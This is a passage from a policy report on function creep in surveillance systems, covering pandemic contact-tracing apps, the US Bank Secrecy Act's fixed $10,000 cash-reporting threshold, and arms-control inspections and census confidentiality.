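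The commission punished five people. It removed the most senior, Feng Xianbin, from his party and government posts, demoted a second official and gave demerits to the other three. The penalties were disciplinary, not criminal. In February 2020, China's internet regulator had banned the use of pandemic data for other purposes, so this misuse broke existing rules.

In the Henan case, unlike the police cases, nobody outside the health system needed to obtain the data. Officials already had the power to change a person's code and used it to restrict movement for a political purpose. A ban on sharing the data with the police would not have stopped them.

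### Israel's counter-terrorism system

Before the pandemic, Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, received data from phone companies for counter-terrorism, including phone locations. In March 2020 the government issued emergency regulations that let the Shin Bet use this data to find people who had been near covid patients, so it did not need to build an app or persuade anyone to install one.

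This was a large change of purpose, but the government announced it, and opponents challenged it in court within days. In April 2020 Israel's High Court ruled that the tracking could continue only if parliament authorised it by law, which parliament did that summer. In March 2021 the court restricted tracking to patients who did not cooperate with contact tracers. The government briefly revived broader tracking when the Omicron variant appeared that November, then dropped it within days.

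The episode is a weak fit for Koops's definition of function creep, because the change was not imperceptible. But it shows that a system can acquire a new purpose very quickly when the data already exists and an emergency makes the new use seem worthwhile. It also makes it hard to argue that systems only expand towards policing.

### How phones could match contacts without a central list

Apple and Google designed their exposure notification system to warn people without telling the authorities whom they had met. The companies released it in May 2020 as a phone function that public-health authorities could use in their own apps. Germany's official Corona-Warn-App used it, and the country also had a separate system called Luca.

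Each phone generated a new random key every day and kept it on the device. The phone used this key to calculate short identifiers and broadcast a different one every 10 to 20 minutes. Without the key, nobody could tell that two identifiers came from the same phone. Nearby phones stored the identifiers for about two weeks, along with the signal strength, which roughly indicated distance.

A user who tested positive could choose to upload the daily keys from the days when they might have been infectious. The server published these keys, and the other users' phones regularly downloaded them. Each phone recalculated the identifiers from these keys and compared them with those it had stored. If there was a match, and the contact had been close and long enough, the phone warned its owner without having to report the match to the server.

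The server therefore had a list of random keys from infected users, with no record of whom those users had met or where. The police could already download almost everything that a court order for the list would have given them.

TraceTogether and the Apple-Google system both stored contacts on people's phones. The crucial difference was that Singapore's health authority had a key that could turn TraceTogether's stored identifiers into phone numbers, and the Apple-Google system had no such key. Luca was even easier for the police to use, because it recorded who had been at a particular restaurant. 9to5Mac pointed out that nobody could have misused the Apple-Google system the way Luca was, because it did not track locations.

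This protection had limits. Police who seized two people's phones and got past their security might, in principle, compare the keys on one with the identifiers on the other. Central processing also does not always make people trackable. *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* (Hoepman, 2021) proposed two centralised methods designed to prevent anyone from tracing a device's past locations, so Luca and the Apple-Google system are not the only options.

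### What public health gave up

*Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2020) gives Singapore's reasons for rejecting the Apple-Google system. Singapore's own system helped contact tracers work out who had infected whom, which Balakrishnan considered the only way to find carriers without symptoms. He also wanted a person, not a phone, to tell people that they had been exposed.

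Bay and colleagues gave further reasons for involving human tracers. Bluetooth cannot detect whether two people met outdoors or in a badly ventilated room, but a tracer can ask. Tracers can also reach a contact's own contacts before that contact has tested positive. With the Apple-Google system, the authorities could not do this from the app's data or check whether someone who received a warning had isolated.

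These were real losses, but their size is uncertain. MDDI said digital tools had cut the average time for contact tracing in Singapore from four days to less than a day and a half. That figure combines TraceTogether with SafeEntry and other tools, so it does not show how much of the time saved depended on identifying contacts centrally.

The Apple-Google system could also be useful without giving contact tracers people's names. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the England and Wales app, which used the system, had prevented roughly 300,000 to 600,000 infections in its first three months. The range is wide because they used two different methods.

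Detailed records are also useful only if health officials have time to act on them. When infections in Berlin rose too high, the city's districts stopped tracing every case and recommended the anonymous Corona-Warn-App, according to a government answer published by Berlin's state parliament. Without Luca, health offices could still trace outbreaks in places such as care homes.

### How much difference did design make?

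| System | Architecture | Legal limit | Secondary use | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Contacts stored on devices; health authority could identify them | No exemption from police powers at first; seven kinds of serious offence from 2021 | Police used data in a murder investigation | New law, then closure and deletion |
| Luca, Germany | Encrypted visit records; health office and venue both needed to unlock them | Contact tracing only | Police contacted 21 restaurant guests | Apology and investigation; prosecutors later found the access lawful |
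| SafeWA, Western Australia | Central record of visits | No bar on police access until June 2021 | Police obtained data twice | Statutory ban |
| Health codes, Henan | Officials could change a person's code centrally | Ban on non-pandemic uses | Red codes for 1,317 bank depositors | Five people disciplined |
| Shin Bet tracking, Israel | Central access to phone-company data | Security uses; covid tracing added in 2020 | Contact tracing | Court required a law, then narrowed the use |
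| Apple-Google system | Matching on phones; no central list of contacts | Varied by country | No publicly known police use of a contact list | Not applicable |

The best evidence that design mattered comes from Germany, where Luca and the Corona-Warn-App operated at the same time. Police in Mainz could get a list of guests from Luca despite a legal ban, but the Corona-Warn-App held no such list. The comparison is imperfect, because a list of people at a restaurant is much more useful to a detective than a set of Bluetooth contacts. Police would probably have been less interested in the Corona-Warn-App even if it had stored names.

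The effects of design are harder to separate from those of politics when comparing countries. A government that chose the Apple-Google system may already have been more cautious about surveillance, and its police might not have used a central database even if there had been one. The cases in the table are also well known largely because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often pandemic systems were misused.

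The Apple-Google design also depended on the companies that controlled it. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales because it would have prompted infected users to upload a history of the venues they had visited. This kept the system within its original limits against a government's wishes, but it also meant that two private companies decided what a public-health authority could collect. The same companies could have changed the rules and the software to allow more collection.

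## Why do fixed financial reporting thresholds cover more over time?

American banks automatically report customers to the government whenever they pay in or take out more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whereas police in Singapore had to ask for contact-tracing data case by case. The Treasury chose the $10,000 threshold in 1972, when it was slightly more than the median American household earned in a year. It has never raised the threshold, which is now less than the price of many used cars, so the rule covers much smaller sums in real terms than it did in 1972.

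### What banks report and who can search it

The rule comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires financial institutions to keep records and file reports that help the authorities investigate crime. Congress left the details to the Treasury, whose Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) now runs the system.

A currency transaction report covers cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious. It gives the customer's name, address and taxpayer number, and identifies anyone who handled the cash on the customer's behalf. A suspicious activity report covers a transaction that might involve a crime, usually from $5,000 at a bank or $2,000 at a money services business, such as a cheque casher or currency exchange. Splitting a deposit to avoid the $10,000 report is a crime called structuring, even if the money was obtained legally. Banks must report suspected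 structuring, so people can also be reported for staying below the threshold.

Banks and credit unions filed about 84% of currency reports in fiscal year 2023, casinos about 10% and money services businesses about 4%, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The reports go into a FinCEN database that 327 law enforcement agencies, 165 federal and 162 state or local, could search directly in mid-2023. The count excludes intelligence agencies but counts each federal prosecutor's office separately. Officers can search the database without a warrant, and almost half of the agencies search the reports as a standard step in every investigation.

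No such shared database existed in 1970. The number of users has since grown, and some agencies can now copy the data in bulk and combine it with their own records. Nine federal agencies had agreements to do this in March 2023, and the Drug Enforcement Administration was seeking one in 2024. Agencies must log their staff's use of the copied data, but FinCEN does not track that use. The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (February 2026) found deficiencies in how FinCEN granted bulk access, notified the public about its records and made agreements with the agencies using them, according to Orrick's *Treasury’s OIG reports on FinCEN BSA data management compliance* (2026).

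### From secret accounts to the border

Tax evasion and organised crime were part of the case for the Act from the start. Its supporters worried about Americans hiding money in secret foreign accounts, and Congress asked for reports useful in "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations". That wording covers almost any offence, so later uses seldom needed new legal authority.

Congress still added purposes for financial reporting. In 1986, a drug law made money laundering a federal crime. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added intelligence work against international terrorism. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 added the prevention of money laundering and terrorism financing, and information-sharing between banks and agencies.

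The law's stated purposes are a poor guide to how investigators use the reports. In GAO's survey, an estimated 92% of agencies at least occasionally found currency reports relevant to fraud and 74% to drug trafficking, but only 20% to terrorism. *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), testimony from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the Act, puts terrorism at 0.013% of the reasons for filing suspicious activity reports. Terrorism is rare, so even a useful system would produce few reports about it. But a voter who accepted the 2001 expansion as a counter-terrorism measure would not have expected agencies to use the reports so much more often for fraud.

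Since 2025 the Treasury has focused the system more on the border. FinCEN (2026) lists cartels and fentanyl alongside terrorism financing among the priority threats in its publications for fiscal 2025. In February 2025 the government designated six major Mexican cartels as terrorist organisations, which brought much of the drug trade within the law's terrorism purpose without changing the law. Treasury officials have also worked with the Homeland Security Task Force on using bank reports, according to the law firm Buchalter (2026).

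Financial reporting then expanded into immigration enforcement. In June 2026, FinCEN asked banks to look for financial activity associated with undocumented workers and their employers, treating some of it as a possible sign of money laundering or fraud (Novak (2026), in *Treasury Urges More AML Monitoring While Shedding Key Transparency Tool, Critics Say*). That August, it published an analysis of nearly $5 billion in transactions that banks had linked to suspected human smuggling between 2023 and 2025.

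Smuggling people for money is a serious crime, and an employer who pays workers off the books may be evading tax, so both fit the 1970 wording. The system's legal purpose was always broad, so, as with secret searches under section 213, the change is clearest when measured against the case made to the public for the system.

### How inflation lowers a threshold

GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. With inflation of around 3% a year since then, that would be close to $80,000 in 2026. If the Treasury had raised the threshold in line with inflation, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer currency reports in every year from 2014 to 2023.

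The effect is so large because small transactions greatly outnumber large ones. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports filed in fiscal 2023. A power law is a simple way to describe this pattern. If *N(T)* is the number of transactions above a threshold *T*, then:

*N(T) = C × T^(−a)*

Here *C* depends on the total number of transactions, and the exponent *a* describes how quickly transactions become rarer as the amounts increase. With *a* = 1.5, doubling the threshold leaves about 35% as many transactions above it, which matches GAO's result.

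Now suppose that all prices rise by a factor *k*, and every cash transaction rises with them. A transaction once worth *x* is now worth *kx*, so it exceeds the fixed threshold *T* if *x* was greater than *T/k*. The number of transactions above the threshold becomes:

*C × (T/k)^(−a) = k^a × C × T^(−a) = k^a × N(T)*

The number of reports therefore rises by a factor of *k^a*. If prices rise eightfold and *a* is 1.5, banks file about 23 times as many reports. At the same *a*, inflation of 3% a year doubles the number in about 16 years.

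The formula applies to any fixed threshold on a quantity that grows in this way. It may apply to AI rules that set thresholds in FLOP (floating-point operations, which measure the computing used to train a model).

### How well the formula fits

GAO's counts by transaction size provide a check on the exponent. The table combines all currency reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and its last two columns are calculated from those counts.

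| Alternative threshold | Share of reports above it | Reports at $10,000 compared with this threshold | Exponent that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 36.1% | 2.8 times as many | 1.47 |
| $30,000 | 21.0% | 4.8 times as many | 1.42 |
| $50,000 | 11.0% | 9.1 times as many | 1.37 |
| $72,880 | 7.1% | 14 times as many | 1.33 |

An exact power law would give the same exponent in every row. Here the exponent falls because very large cash transactions are more common than the smaller ones would suggest. The fixed threshold produced about 14 times as many reports as one adjusted for inflation to 2023 would have. For an eightfold price rise, the same data suggest about 15 or 16 times as many, not 23. The simple formula correctly predicts an increase but overstates its size if the exponent comes from transactions just above $10,000.

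These multiples compare two possible thresholds in the same period. They do not mean that banks file 14 times as many reports as they did in 1972, because population and economic growth have since added transactions, while cards have replaced cash in many shops. Some customers keep their deposits small to avoid a report, which distorts the figures near the threshold.

Coverage has also grown because later laws and regulations applied the reporting rules to more kinds of business. In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add together related transactions made on the same day, and software has since made those transactions easier to find. Exemptions introduced in the late 1990s reduced coverage by letting banks stop reporting transactions by some routine business customers.

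Filings have grown more slowly than the formula predicts. They rose 62%, from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Consumer prices rose about 69% over the same period, so with an exponent of 1.5, filings should have more than doubled. The move away from cash and the wider use of exemptions probably explain some of the gap. Inflation is only one influence on the total, but it keeps raising the number of filings as long as the threshold stays fixed.

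Some banks also collect information well below the legal threshold, because a clerk handling a $600 deposit cannot know whether the same person will bring in another $9,500 that afternoon. One large bank told GAO that it starts recording who brings in cash at $500, and another bank's representative said many banks do so for every cash transaction. Most of this information never reaches the government, but customers still have to provide it.

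### Is this function creep?

Inflation changes the reach of a rule without changing its text, much as mobile phones did with Sweden's surveillance powers. This change also fits the "imperceptible" part of Koops's definition, since no single year's inflation turns a report about exceptional sums into one about fairly ordinary sums.

The size of the threshold mattered to the Act's legality. The Supreme Court upheld the reporting rules by six votes to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Two justices in the majority, Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, accepted the rules as the Treasury had written them, but warned that a significant extension would raise difficult constitutional questions. Inflation has since had nearly the same effect as cutting the threshold to about $1,250 in 1972 prices, which would have invited a challenge on that ground if the Treasury had done it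 openly.

The widening may have begun as an oversight, but officials have known about it for at least two decades without changing the threshold. FinCEN considered the threshold in a 2004 study and asked for views on it again in 2019. Congress then ordered a review in the 2020 Act, with a report due in January 2022. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still answering questions about the missing report in September 2026 (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

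### How often anyone looks at the reports

Banks and other institutions filed 20.5 million currency reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Suspicious activity reports rose again to 4.8 million in 2025 (OlarteMoure, *Where Dirty Money Stops*, 2026).

Police open very few of the currency reports. By September 2023, they had used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed over the previous ten years. During 2023 alone, they accessed fewer than 3% of those reports, including through searches on agencies' own systems.

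These percentages are rough measures of use. They can overstate it, because an officer can download 5,000 reports in a batch without reading them, and one tax-investigation system counts a report as accessed whenever it appears on a page with other information. They can also understate it, because an officer can read details on a search screen without opening the report, and the portal does not count that. Reports that name many people also turn up in more searches, which probably explains why officers accessed more than half of the reports with over 50 parties in 2023.

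Unread reports can be useful even when the access rate is low, because nobody knows in advance which ones investigators will need. The government made a similar argument for collecting phone records in bulk, but this reasoning could justify keeping almost any large collection. The access rate still shows how many people's transactions the government stores for each one that an investigator looks up.

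FinCEN's estimate of filing costs works out to about $3.40 per currency report, but several banks and credit unions gave GAO figures between $10 and $81. They said FinCEN had left out much of the staff time spent checking reports before filing.

### The case for a low threshold

Most law enforcement agencies want to keep the threshold at $10,000. GAO estimated that 91% consider currency reports important to their investigations or prosecutions, and 76% think a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. About half said a lower threshold would help them, but only a quarter thought the $10,000 threshold should change.

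Investigators value the reports partly because they identify the person who brought in the cash, which ordinary bank records may not show. The threshold also hinders criminals who never trigger a report. A drug dealer with $50,000 in cash has to risk a report or split the money into smaller deposits, known as structuring, which may make the bank suspicious. Banks and other institutions identified more than 900,000 apparent cases of structuring each year from 2019 to 2023.

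Criminal investigators at the US federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), have published the most detailed defence of the threshold. Their *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) says the investigators searched Bank Secrecy Act filings more than 3.9 million times in fiscal 2025 and checked 94% of their cases against them. In 46% of new investigations, a main subject had a currency report below $20,000, which a $20,000 threshold would have removed.

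This is good evidence that investigators find people they care about in the smaller reports, but weaker evidence that they need those reports. A restaurant owner under investigation for tax fraud probably handles a lot of cash, so we would expect a matching report, and the same owner may also have larger reports. Only 11.7% of the new investigations started with any Bank Secrecy Act filing, and 9.2% of those started with a currency report, which is about 1% of all new investigations. Currency reports mainly add information to cases that investigators have already opened.

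About 90% of agencies told GAO that they could have used suspicious activity reports instead of currency reports, and 64% said they could have done so with similar efficiency. Yet 75% thought that abolishing currency reports and relying on suspicious activity reports would harm their work. These answers may both be true, since an agency may not need currency reports in most cases but still need them in a few important ones.

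GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of unused reports without compromising their value, perhaps by raising the threshold. The IRS investigators disagreed, and GAO's data partly support them. Police accessed 8.5% of reports above $72,880 through the portal, compared with 5.0% of those between $10,000 and $20,000. But there are so many small reports that nearly nine in ten of all the reports police accessed were for $72,880 or less. Fully adjusting the threshold for inflation would have removed most of the reports that police accessed, along with an even larger share of those they didn't.

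The amount of cash is therefore a poor guide to which reports will be useful. Exempting low-risk businesses might remove more unused reports and hinder investigators less. Petrol stations and grocery shops generate millions of reports, and police open these reports less often than average. Officials from three federal law enforcement agencies, including the IRS investigators, told GAO that they supported wider exemptions for low-risk cash businesses.

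### The $200 border orders

The Treasury can also lower the threshold deliberately. A geographic targeting order lets FinCEN impose extra reporting duties in a particular area for up to 180 days at a time. In March 2025, FinCEN used one to require money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California to report cash transactions of $200 or more, which is about $26 in 1972 prices.

The Treasury presented the order as a measure against drug cartels. The order required small firms that cash cheques and send money abroad to report a large share of their everyday transactions, and several of them sued. In May 2025 a federal judge in Texas blocked enforcement against ten businesses (Bloomberg Law's *Bondi Again Blocked From Enforcing Money Transfer Reports Rule* (2025)). Two days later the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California (2025) blocked the order throughout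 its district while the case there continued.

A federal appeals court upheld the California injunction by two votes to one on 13 July 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). The majority thought that FinCEN could not impose such broad duties on a whole category of business without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments. The law firm McDermott says in *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* that this reasoning also casts doubt on later orders. But the ruling is preliminary and applies only in one district. According to the campaign site Papers, Please! (2026), the judges also declined to decide whether the order was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, so the ruling leaves open whether the order violates the privacy of the firms' customers.

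Before the appeal ended, FinCEN replaced its first order, which expired in September 2025, with one that set the threshold at $1,000 but covered a larger area (Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN’s reporting order for businesses* (2026)). Seven weeks after the appeal ruling, FinCEN issued another $1,000 order for parts of Texas and New Mexico, which runs until 1 March 2027 (National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026)).

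The lawsuits and FinCEN's own revisions have made the orders less severe but haven't ended them. FinCEN has now used a temporary power along parts of the border for about a year and a half by issuing repeated orders. British police kept their stop and search power in force across London in a similar way.

### Where reporting has shrunk

Financial monitoring has also contracted, most sharply in the reporting of who owns companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed with the 2020 anti-money-laundering law, required most small companies to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were, meaning the people who really owned or controlled them. The aim was to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN had expected more than 30 million companies to file in the first year.

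In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, along with American owners. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report. The change came little more than a year after the system started and removed nearly everyone it was meant to cover.

Whether this was an improvement depends on the value of the information. The exemption spared millions of small firms a filing, but Novak reports criticism that the Treasury is asking banks to detect more crime while denying them data that would help. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) found that official searches of the database trended downward between June 2024 and March 2026, even as FinCEN continued to give agencies access in stages.

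The Treasury made this cut quickly because it could change who must report by regulation, without asking Congress to repeal the Act. A later administration could try to bring domestic companies back in the same way, so the cut is less secure than a repeal would have been.

Regulators also abandoned one expansion before it took effect. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold at which financial institutions must keep identifying records for cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. They withdrew the plan in November 2026, and FinCEN dropped a related proposal on passing such information between institutions (EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026)). Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* adds that the proposal would have applied the requirements to cryptocurrency. The thresholds for keeping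 records and for passing them on both stay at $3,000, and inflation will continue to lower their real value.

Congress has not yet raised the $10,000 threshold. A House bill introduced in March 2025 would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade group whose members have to file the reports, supports the bill but says that government officials raised concerns about a higher threshold. The bill was in committee in early 2026 (BillTrack50, 2025). The STREAMLINE Act, a Senate bill, was introduced and sent to committee on 20 October 2025 (BillTrack50, *STREAMLINE Act*, 2025). It would make the same change and raise the main thresholds for suspicious activity reports from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000 (Senator Kennedy's office, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025).

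According to GAO's figures, a $30,000 threshold would have removed about 79% of the currency reports filed between 2014 and 2023. Adjusted for inflation, that threshold would still be less than half the original.

The Treasury could raise the threshold without Congress because it set the figure by regulation. Lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to do so in July 2026. She said that senior officials might take steps to raise it, although a related rule proposal did not include the change (Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September, Bessent told the House that the Treasury was working on increases linked to how long a bank had known its customer. Such a rule could raise the threshold for established businesses but keep the 1972 figure for new customers and people who often change banks.

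## Which monitoring systems kept to their purpose?

Some monitoring systems have kept close to their founding purpose for decades, even though police, armies or intelligence agencies wanted to use them for more. Five good candidates are international nuclear safeguards, chemical-weapons inspections, the US census, US gun background checks and Germany's lorry toll. All five have exceptions, and the census has a very serious one. A sixth system, which detects nuclear tests, is now also used for a second purpose that few people object to.

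| System | How long it has held | Who had a motive to widen it | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Since the early 1970s, with more data from 1997 | Intelligence agencies and military planners | Consent of the inspected state, shared control by rivals |
| Chemical-weapons inspections | Since 1997, with a new task from 2018 | Rival states, commercial competitors | Managed access, shared control by rivals |
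| US census | 1929 to 1942, and again since 1947 | The army, police and regulators | A statutory bar, the need for public trust |
| US gun checks | Since 1998, with next-day deletion since 2004 | The FBI, firearms inspectors, gun-control groups | Deletion, a statutory bar, organised gun owners |
| German lorry toll | Since 2005 | Police and interior ministers | A statutory bar that parliament tightened |
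| Nuclear-test monitoring | Widened after 2004 | Tsunami-warning centres, scientists | Very little, as member states agreed to the change |

### Nuclear safeguards

The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. By its own count, in 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

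Most of this work is accounting. Each state keeps records of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. For each part of a plant, the agency then calculates how much material is unaccounted for and how uncertain that figure is.

The IAEA's model agreement from the early 1970s limits safeguards to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that states do not divert material to weapons. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can require inspectors to read sensitive designs on its own premises, and can object to individual inspectors. The agency may not pass what it learns to other governments, except for specific information that its board needs.

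The purpose of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards has not changed, but the agency now collects more data. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the agency. In 1997 the agency adopted an additional protocol, which each state can choose whether to accept. States that accept it report on more activities, including uranium mining, and open more places to inspectors. Hibbs (2012) wrote in *Intel Inside* that specialists later spent a decade quietly redesigning the safeguards system without explaining it to the agency's member states.

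Governments also give the agency intelligence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, found that they seemed to be sharing more, particularly about Iran. He thinks verification depends on this, because inspectors can enter a site openly but spies are better at finding out which site to visit. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that an international body can act on such intelligence if it can keep the details secret.

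Iran says the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has passed information to its adversaries. In Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025), an Iranian parliamentary adviser claimed that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports a similar accusation that November by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. There is no public proof of either claim. Israel and the United States have their own spies, so an attack on an inspected site does not show that the agency supplied the target.

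The agency's secrecy is imperfect, though. Grossi said in 2025 that Iran had itself obtained and studied confidential agency documents (Shafaq News, *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*, 2025). In November 2026, journalists saw the agency's confidential report on Iran (Los Angeles Times, *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). According to that report, Iran was still refusing access to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025. Its main stated reason was the threat of further attacks, but it also wanted assurance that nobody would misuse information about its programme.

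### How the United States used inspections in Iraq

UN inspections in Iraq show what can happen when one government supplies the equipment. After the 1991 war, the Security Council created UNSCOM, a commission to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. It relied heavily on staff and technology lent by governments.

UNSCOM's cameras eventually watched more than 300 Iraqi sites. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays began sending the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. UNSCOM's leaders did not know this, and the messages had little to do with banned weapons. One inspector said UNSCOM had no interest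 in "the troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps.

UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate eavesdropping operation, meant to detect Iraqi efforts to hide weapons. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said the United States took over even that operation in March 1998, according to an article republished by Global Policy Forum.

The account of the hidden antennas comes from unnamed officials and classified documents. Rolf Ekeus, who ran UNSCOM when the relays were installed, doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. But US spokesmen declined to repeat their earlier denials, and Gellman's sources described the operation in detail.

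A UN panel soon recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible and monitor Iraq only to carry out Security Council resolutions (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). In December 1999 the council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

### Why rivals accept some inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why this kind of misuse is so damaging. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see must not give a rival a large military advantage. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The world then took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

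Their model makes the first half of this trade-off precise. Without inspectors, an arms deal can hold only if

*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k*

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose. *S* is the benefit the deal creates, which a cheat stands to lose. *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and *δ* discounts the future. On the right, *G* is what a cheat gains from success and *k* is the cost of trying.

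Inspectors raise *τ*. If *λ* is 10%, raising *τ* from 20% to 80% increases the chance that cheating is discovered from 28% to 82%. But inspectors may also learn where a base is weakly defended, which makes attacking it more attractive. If that advantage is too large, the monitoring side may break the deal itself, and no level of inspection will satisfy both countries.

Sometimes the two kinds of information cannot be separated. Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that must reveal where its bases are before it can prove that they hold no banned weapons. Rivals therefore tend to accept inspections only where there are few valuable secrets to steal, or where they can hide them.

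### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides such a way. Most inspections are routine. States declare the plants that work with certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. According to guidance from Britain's energy department, DESNZ, most but not all declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection.

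Any member state can also request a challenge inspection of a declared or undeclared site in another member state. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, permits only specially designated inspectors to carry one out. Because a challenge could lead inspectors into a missile factory or a company's laboratory, the treaty allows managed access, which lets the site shield anything irrelevant to chemical weapons.

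Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. They can limit the analysis of a sample to checking for particular chemicals, so that it does not reveal a company's formula. In a large complex, inspectors may have to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

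The treaty's confidentiality annex is as binding as its main text, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. But managed access has yet to face its hardest test, a challenge inspection. Governments have tried the procedure only in practice exercises, and no state had requested an inspection when Greengarden (2020) called the idea "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

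The OPCW's role has also widened once over rivals' objections. In June 2018, after repeated chemical attacks in Syria, member states voted 82 to 24 to let it identify who was responsible for such attacks. Russia said this went beyond the treaty. The new task still concerned chemical weapons, and the vote was public, so the change was closer to an open amendment than to the secret use of UNSCOM. The vote passed despite Russia's objection, which shows that shared control does not give every rival a veto.

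### The US census before and after 1942

A 1929 law protected the confidentiality of US census answers by restricting their use to statistical purposes (Anderson and Seltzer, 2006). In March 1942, less than four months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Congress overrode that protection with Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Secretary release census records to other agencies for use in the war (Anderson and Seltzer, 2006). The Census Bureau, which had a duty to protect the records, helped lobby for the Act, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

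One way the Census Bureau helped the army was by supplying neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans on the West Coast, where the government was about to force them into camps. Kenneth Prewitt, a former census director, said in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that these counts named nobody but showed which blocks to search. Withholding names did not protect Japanese Americans, because the government was pursuing them as a group.

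The bureau also released names. In August 1943 the Secret Service asked for a list of Japanese Americans in the Washington area, and the bureau produced one with 76 people (The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*). According to Scientific American's *Confirmed*, the researchers found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, none about Japanese Americans. Within a few years, others had apparently begun trying to use a power adopted for the war.

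Confidentiality returned in 1947, and the bar on releasing individual answers has been much stronger since. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that a regulator could demand the copies of census forms that companies kept in their own files, but Congress closed this gap the next year. In 1980 FBI agents took a search warrant to a census office in Colorado but did not get the forms.

Data about groups remains less protected than data about individuals. The Census Bureau apologised in 2000 for its role in the internment of Japanese Americans (History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data*), but in 2004 news emerged that it had given the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by zip code, according to Fordham University. The bureau has kept its promise to protect individuals' data for the nearly eighty years since the war, but it broke that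 promise during the internment, when doing so would hurt people most.

### Gun checks and next-day deletion

Since 1998, licensed US gun dealers have had to ask the FBI or a state agency whether a buyer may legally own a gun. The Brady Act, which created the checks, bars the federal government from using them to build a registry of guns or gun owners. The act did not say how long the FBI could keep the record of an approved sale.

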